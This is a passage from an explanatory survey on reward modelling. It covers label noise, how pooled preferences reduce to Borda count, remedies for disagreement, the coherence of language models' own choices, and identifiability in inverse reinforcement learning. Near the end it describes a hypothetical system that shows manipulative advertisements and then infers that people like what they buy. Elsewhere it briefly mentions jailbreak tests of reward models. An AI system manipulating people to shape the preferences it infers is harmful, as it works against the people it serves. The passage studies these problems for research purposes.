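Because the weaker preferences were so unstable, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with a "much better" answer. It predicted 72.8% of these choices, compared with 59.6% for a language model prompted to judge without training. If 15% of the labels are errors, even a model that predicted everyone's stable preferences perfectly would match only about 85% of the labels, so 72.8% is closer to the best achievable score than it appears. But this score covers only the clearest 43% of the choices in which people preferred one response.

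Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets that use 100-point scales for cases in which one person happened to rate two nearly identical items. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, they found 683 such cases. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these (20%). One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the corresponding figure was 36%. However, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning, so some of the rating differences may have been reasonable. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 17% of the rating differences exceeded 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

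Attention tests don't screen out all inconsistent annotators, since Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies even among people who passed them. They also found that filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

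This doesn't show that the filtered ratings are better. If someone rates every prompt between 90 and 100, their ratings can never differ by 15 points, so the consistency measure favours people who find everything very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

Asking annotators to confirm their answers may not help much either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare chatbot responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice in 91% of the 200 cases, and many justified a choice they had not made. The page didn't show both responses side by side, so this was partly a test of memory for unfamiliar text. The original labels were also still correct. Even so, the result is a reason for caution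 about reconciliation, because someone who accepts an answer they never gave may just as easily accept a suggested correction.

### How much wrong labels matter

Random labeling errors do limited damage if there are enough labels. Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time, and someone then reverses a random 20% of the labels. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The log-odds drop from 1.39 to 0.75, so the gap between the fitted scores almost halves, but A still ranks first.

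Wu found the same pattern in experiments that trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of its labels at random. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small network and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy barely changed at first, falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed. Wu treats the shrinking gap as hidden damage, but the example above suggests that a correctly fitted model should show some shrinkage when labels are noisier.

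Other experiments also found gradual losses. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the labels with random ones reduced accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 75.7%. About half of the random labels would still be correct by chance, so this is a milder test than reversing half the labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons with 33.6% of the labels wrong. The reward models still improved with size roughly as predicted, although the fit was slightly looser. The simulated errors followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which is the most favourable case.

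Errors that depend on the responses are more harmful. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels for which the reward model's scores were closest, the model's preference changed on 40% of pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed its preference on only 23%. Real annotators wouldn't get every close comparison wrong, but the retest above suggests they make more mistakes on them.

Wu also tested the use of a faulty reward model to select responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, the faulty model selected the one it scored highest, and another reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected response. With half the labels reversed, the selected responses were no better than random ones. The faulty model's own scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so the responses would have appeared to improve steadily to a developer who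 checked only those scores.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in three human-labelled datasets at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP. Such estimates are hard to interpret when the choices are partly a matter of taste, because a minority preference can look like a wrong label.

A label that contradicts a known goal may not be a random mistake. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels for two simulated robot-hand datasets contradicted the programmed reward 55% and 60% of the time. Random guessing would contradict it only half the time. The annotators may have been judging the movements by a different standard, in which case more labels would only make the reward model fit that standard more closely.

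### Why pooling amounts to Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, their interpretation of the instructions or a lapse of attention. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on pooled labels combines these hidden differences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

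As in the earlier three-pair fit, the model's expected number of wins for each response equals the actual number. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of total wins.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them in the order B, C, A. Everyone answers without error, and each pair appears equally often.

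| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. It predicts that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% do. Without C, the model would have ranked A first. The ranking of two good responses can therefore depend on which poor response they are compared with.

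B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. The problem is that the developers may not realise they have chosen a voting rule. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the majority claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of the labels favor responses that omit them, so the reward model learns to score those responses higher.

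No method can solve this in general using comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a case where even unlimited comparisons produce a ranking that differs from the ranking by average utility. Under mild conditions, the two rankings agree if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Weighting people by how much they care isn't always desirable, because it gives more power to those with the most extreme preferences.

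The theorem assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and pairs drawn uniformly at random, and none of these conditions holds exactly in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as developers collect more data. Borda count therefore indicates what pooling tends to do but does not precisely describe any deployed reward model.

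### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to ordinary pooling. The table shows what each would do with the 60% and 40% groups above.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | B first |
| Cleaning labels to match the majority | A first, with no trace of the minority |
| Modelling annotators separately | One ranking for each group |
| Predicting distributions | A wide range of scores for A, so a cautious rule picks B |
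| A preference model that permits cycles | A, because it beats every alternative |

*CleanRM* (2026) notes that networks trained on noisy labels can memorise the errors, and uses a small number of clean labels to correct for them. This works well when a comparison has a right answer, such as which of two summaries contains a factual error, but on matters of taste the "clean" label is just the checker's preference.

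Modelling annotators separately preserves stable disagreements and lets a chatbot adapt to its users. However, developers can learn little about a person's tastes from nine judgements, two of which may be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues add that developers should first check whether annotators have stable preferences to model. They also argue that people may interpret a word like "helpful" differently, in which case clearer instructions would be better than a separate model for each person. Even with accurate models of both groups in the example, developers need a rule for choosing a response when the same one has to serve everyone.

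The distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues predicts a range of possible scores for each response. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that hidden differences matter. The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which standard applied to each label. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

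| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is a value near the bottom of the predicted range, so a response scores well only if it does well by both standards. The improvement came entirely from this caution, because scoring by the average of the same distribution did worse than ordinary training. However, a response that half the annotators misread can produce the same wide range as one that divides them on principle, and a cautious rule would penalise both.

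Preference models that permit cycles predict the winner of each pair directly, without giving each response a score. Developers can then look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of choosing responses, possibly at random, that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the three people whose pooled choices form a cycle, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. This treats the three people equally, but a user could ask the same question twice and get a different answer for no apparent reason.

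*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested two such models on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several criteria. The researchers created each cycle by using a different criterion for each comparison, and sometimes added a response that beat all the others. When they did, the models first reached 75% accuracy by learning to recognise that response, which gave them three of the six pairs and left them at chance on the other three. They then learned the cycle and approached 100%. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

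The experiment shows that these models can learn cycles, but not that human preferences contain many of them. In this dataset, recording the criterion would have removed the contradiction. A model that permits cycles can also learn cycles caused by annotators' mistakes, in which case its better fit would be misleading.

### What a checkable dataset would contain

Developers can't choose sensibly between these remedies without knowing where the contradictions come from. Most of the earlier design checklist applies here, including an identifier for each person, but preference datasets have additional requirements.

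- At least three responses to some prompts, with the same person judging every pair. Someone who judges three responses to each of ten prompts, and does so twice, makes 60 comparisons. With a 20% error rate and a stable ranking, they would produce about 1.6 cycles in each round, but the same cycle would appear in both rounds for only 0.17 of the ten prompts on average. Two or three recurring cycles would therefore be hard to explain as independent errors.
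- Several annotators for each of these prompts, so that developers can compare people's agreement with themselves and with one another.
- Some prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend these for detecting preferences that depend on how the question is put.
- Annotators' own accounts of the standard they applied. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will pass every consistency check.
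- The original labels, including ties, the strength of each preference, the order of the responses and any answers the developers removed. Other researchers can then test whether a filter changed the result.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that checking everything would be expensive and suggest repeating a small subset of the questions. If about a third of answers change on repetition, 1,000 repeated comparisons spread over many people would measure the reversal rate to within about 3 percentage points. Those comparisons would equal 0.3% of a dataset the size of HH-RLHF.

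### Language models' own choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the same sequence to the choices of language models. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, checked the choices for cycles, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, but the paper reports a gap between such utilities and behaviour. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs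 Contain Multitudes*, embedded the choices in tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of outcomes across categories stayed the same, but exchange rates between outcomes typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made outcomes better or worse in seven steps and compared each version with the same alternatives. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often after it improves. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 59% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better (54% and 74%). The test is strict, because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure, but it can expose contradictions that a search for cycles among a fixed list of outcomes would miss.

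## Inferring goals from actions alone

Developers who train a reward model can ask annotators more questions, but an analyst with only a record of someone's actions, such as a driver's route through a city, has to infer the person's goals from that record. Machine learning researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The program looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, that earns as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The reward function resembles a utility function, except that it scores single steps and the person cares about the total.

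### Why many rewards fit

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and describes every reward function that would make it so. One of these is always a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but only because the analyst prefers other solutions.

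Many later methods assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. This is the logit model again, with the long-run reward of each action in place of utility:

P(action a) = e^(βQ(a)) / (sum of e^(βQ) over all actions).

Here Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a and acting optimally from then on, and β is the precision. If the reward were always zero, the model would predict that people take every action equally often, so seeing someone take one of two actions 90% of the time rules out a reward of zero.

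### Rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour depends on a planner as well as a reward function. The planner is whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including all their biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the behaviour.

Suppose someone faces two doors every day and always takes the left one. Three of the many possible explanations are based on planner-reward pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

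| What the person values | How the person plans | Action | Door a helper should open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left door | Always picks the better door | Left | Left |
| The right door | Always picks the worse door by mistake | Left | Right |
| Neither | Goes left out of habit | Left | Either |

Watching for another year would not help, because all three explanations predict the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any behaviour if the analyst allows every possible planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The result holds even if the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem.

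The Boltzmann model avoids the second explanation by requiring β to be positive. If someone goes left 90% of the time, the log-odds of going left are 2.2. A β of 1 implies that the left door is worth 2.2 more than the right, while a β of −1 implies that it is worth 2.2 less and fits the choices equally well. In the earlier models, choices alone could not separate the scale of utility from the noise. If β can be negative, they also cannot determine the sign of the difference in utility between the doors.

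A helper who knows nothing about the planner can't avoid the risk of a large loss. If the door the person wants is worth 1 and the other is worth −1, opening the wrong door loses 2. Choosing by coin toss loses 1 on average, and no rule guarantees a smaller expected loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

The second and third explanations seem contrived, so an analyst might choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward.

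Suppose a person visits 100 buildings and always takes the door that leads to coffee. At least three explanations fit these choices, and they are almost equally simple. The first is that the person wants coffee and plans well. The second is that the person acts from habit and wants nothing. A program for the habit doesn't need a list of 100 doors, because it can calculate what a competent coffee lover would do and then do it, while giving every outcome a reward of zero. This adds only a few instructions to the first explanation. The third is that the person hates coffee and always picks the worst option, which adds only two minus signs to the first.

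Even a few extra instructions can matter, because a common way to favour simplicity halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit of program length. If the minus signs take 10 bits, the sensible explanation starts out 1,024 times as probable as its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the strange explanations are almost as short as the simplest one, but a difference of 10 bits is compatible with that. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that simplicity favours the right answer for someone who plans perfectly.

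However, the odds depend on the programming language. If the language's basic search command finds the lowest value instead of the highest, the planner that picks the worst option may be shorter than the one that picks the best. More observations would never correct the error, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their theorem fails in some languages. They assume a "reasonable" language, but defining one is a long-standing open problem.

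Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is stronger for real people, who make systematic mistakes. A realistic planner has to specify which actions count as mistakes and, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine or chocolate. They argue that these details add information beyond the behaviour itself, so the realistic explanation is longer than a description of the habit. If it needs hundreds of extra bits, a preference for simplicity would overwhelmingly favour the wrong explanation.

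They support this step with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and between individuals, including Slovic and Tversky's experiments on the independence axiom. They call the argument mostly qualitative and state its conclusion as a conjecture. People's disagreement about difficult gambles is limited evidence that they disagree about easier cases. Most people would agree that someone who puts salt in their coffee meant to use sugar, and a short rule might capture many such judgements.

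### What this means for coherence checks

If planning errors are unrestricted, any behaviour is compatible with coherent preferences. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A might rank A first, B second and C third, and always make a mistake when choosing between A and C.

A coherence check therefore needs a limit on errors. Suppose a person chooses between A and C ten times and picks C nine times. The table shows the maximum probability of this result if the person really prefers A and makes independent errors.

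| Highest error rate allowed | Chance of at least nine errors in ten choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 110 million |
| 30% | 0.014% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| No limit | 100% |

The analyst can confidently reject the ranking A, B, C with a limit of 10%, but the same observations are no evidence against it if there is no limit. The tests in earlier sections also depend on assumptions about errors. GARP allows no errors, and the true-and-error model assumes that errors are independent. An analyst who calls behaviour incoherent should say which errors the test allowed.

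### What an assumed planner makes recoverable

Analysts usually fix the planner first and then ask how much they can learn about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable if several reward functions fit even unlimited data. The ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use.

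In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out what an analyst can learn from unlimited observation of a person's behaviour under three common assumptions. If the person is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy (balancing reward against keeping their actions varied), the analyst can recover how the person's reward function ranks all policies. If the person behaves optimally and takes each optimal action some of the time, the analyst can recover the best policies but usually not the ranking of the rest.

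These guarantees apply only in the environment where the analyst observed the person. Suppose someone walks to work in a city where it rains half the time. Walking might be worth 10 in any weather, or 20 in sunshine and 0 in rain. If the person decides before knowing the weather, the average is 10 either way, so the analyst can't tell which is true. In a city where it rains 80% of the time, the averages are 10 and 4. If the bus is worth 6, the person should walk in the first case and take the bus in the second.

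Changing how much future rewards count can cause a similar problem. Suppose a person can take a reward of 10 now or wait one step for 15. With a discount factor of 0.90, a reward one step later counts for 90% of its value, so waiting is worth 13.5. Another reward function adds 900 when the person starts waiting and subtracts 1,000 when the wait ends. These changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.90, because 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, but not at 0.91.

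| Reward function | Taking 10 now | Waiting, at 0.90 | Waiting, at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 10 | 13.5 | 13.65 |
| With the additions | 10 | 13.5 | 3.65 |

A helper that learned the altered function and used a discount factor of 0.91 would wrongly take the 10. Researchers call such additions potential shaping. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the discount factor removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is accurate. But their theorems concern the worst case, and an analyst could reasonably rule out a bonus of 900 for starting to wait.

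Observing people under different conditions can reduce this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider people who have the same reward but two different discount factors, or who act in sufficiently different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a learned reward transfers if the environments are varied enough, even when the analyst can't fully identify it. But varied environments do not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an unrestricted planner can make any reward fit the behavior in every environment.

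### The cost of wrong assumptions

Some mistakes about the planner do little harm. Skalse and Abate show that an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality but gets the amount of noise wrong still recovers the right ranking of policies. The analyst can also recover the best policies if people take every action some of the time but the best actions most often. A method that assumes optimal behaviour is not robust to mistakes about the planner.

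Getting the discount factor or the effects of actions slightly wrong can do much more harm. People may not even have a constant discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones, describes people better.

Suppose a cake gives someone 6 units of pleasure immediately and makes them feel ill an hour later, causing 8 units of discomfort. They discount each amount by dividing it by one plus the delay in hours. At the bakery door, the cake is worth 6 − 8/2 = 2, so they buy it. Three hours earlier, it is worth 6/4 − 8/5 = −0.1, so they plan a route that avoids the bakery. With a constant discount factor, the cake's value would have the same sign at both times. An analyst who assumed a constant factor and saw only the purchases would conclude that the person is better off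 near bakeries.

Hyperbolic discounting explains both the plan and the purchase, but it doesn't show which of them a helper should respect. Treating the purchase as a mistake requires a further judgement about what is good for the person.

Wrong assumptions are more dangerous when the system inferring preferences can also influence behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. Suppose the software assigns a 10% probability to such purchases reflecting what a person really wants. Without the advertisement, the person's purchases are worth 10. With it, they are worth 80 if the new desire is genuine and 5 if it isn't. The expected value of showing the advertisement is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.5, which is more than 10, so the software shows it, although it will probably leave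 the person worse off.

### Modelling and learning biases

An early alternative to assuming that people are rational was to include particular biases in the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. The method can distinguish only the biases that the analyst includes.

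Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology in *Human irrationality* (2021). Skalse and Abate report that in these tests, wrong models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but less wrong models caused smaller ones. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems. Biased behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour. In one example, rewards lie in two directions near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An analyst who knows that the person is an optimist can therefore tell from the choice which reward is larger.

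In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They learned the planner and the reward in separate steps. According to Skalse and Abate, they concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has extended these methods but still needs assumptions about planning. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers what a demonstrator intended from a few examples and expresses the intention as a computer program. It allows for limits on planning, both in choosing steps and in carrying out movements, but the researchers build those limits into the model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results on partial identification beyond finite lists of situations and actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims for a reward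 that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour, rather than the exact reward, and assumes that some players are close to optimal.

Unknown beliefs can make goals as hard to infer as unknown biases can. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice can call Bob's bet or fold, and calling wins unless Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and judges from his confidence that he has the winning pair. Calling is sensible in both cases, but the goals are opposite. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of uncertainty. It examines which actions an agent might take in new situations, given what the analyst has observed, rather than trying to find the agent's one true model of the world.

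### Information that could break the tie

The analyst can add information about the planner, but each kind depends on an assumption that the original behaviour can't confirm.

| Added information | Use in the two-door example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A task with a known goal | Put €20 behind the right door and tell the person | The person wants the money and plans as usual |
| An explicit question | Ask which door the person wants | People report their goals more accurately than they pursue them |
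| A stated rule about mistakes | Rule out always choosing the worse of two clearly marked doors | The rule is right for this person |

If the person takes the right door for the €20, that is evidence against both alternatives to competent planning. Someone acting from habit would still go left, and so would someone who prefers the right door but always picks the option they value less. If the person still goes left, all three explanations remain possible, because a competent planner might value the left door at more than €20. Several tasks with different prizes would be more informative. Even then, someone who plans well for money may plan badly for their health, so the tasks should resemble the decisions the analyst cares about.

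Asking people about their goals is usually easier, and their answers can cover goals that are hard to turn into a task. But an answer is also an action, so a person who always did the opposite of what they intended would name the wrong door. A more plausible problem is that the person misunderstands the question. Revised choices can provide further evidence of mistakes, but they have the same limitations.

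An analyst can adopt a rule about which choices are mistakes without collecting new data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Narrow rules are the easiest to defend, such as one that treats a choice as a mistake if the person reverses it as soon as they see the label. A broad rule, such as one that counts every unhealthy purchase as a mistake, would replace the person's values with the analyst's.

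The analyst can combine all three by using known-goal tasks to estimate how often people make mistakes, asking people about the cases that remain unclear, and stating the assumptions used to decide the rest. If plausible assumptions still lead to opposite recommendations, a helper should avoid actions that are hard to undo. In the two-door example, it could leave both doors unlocked.
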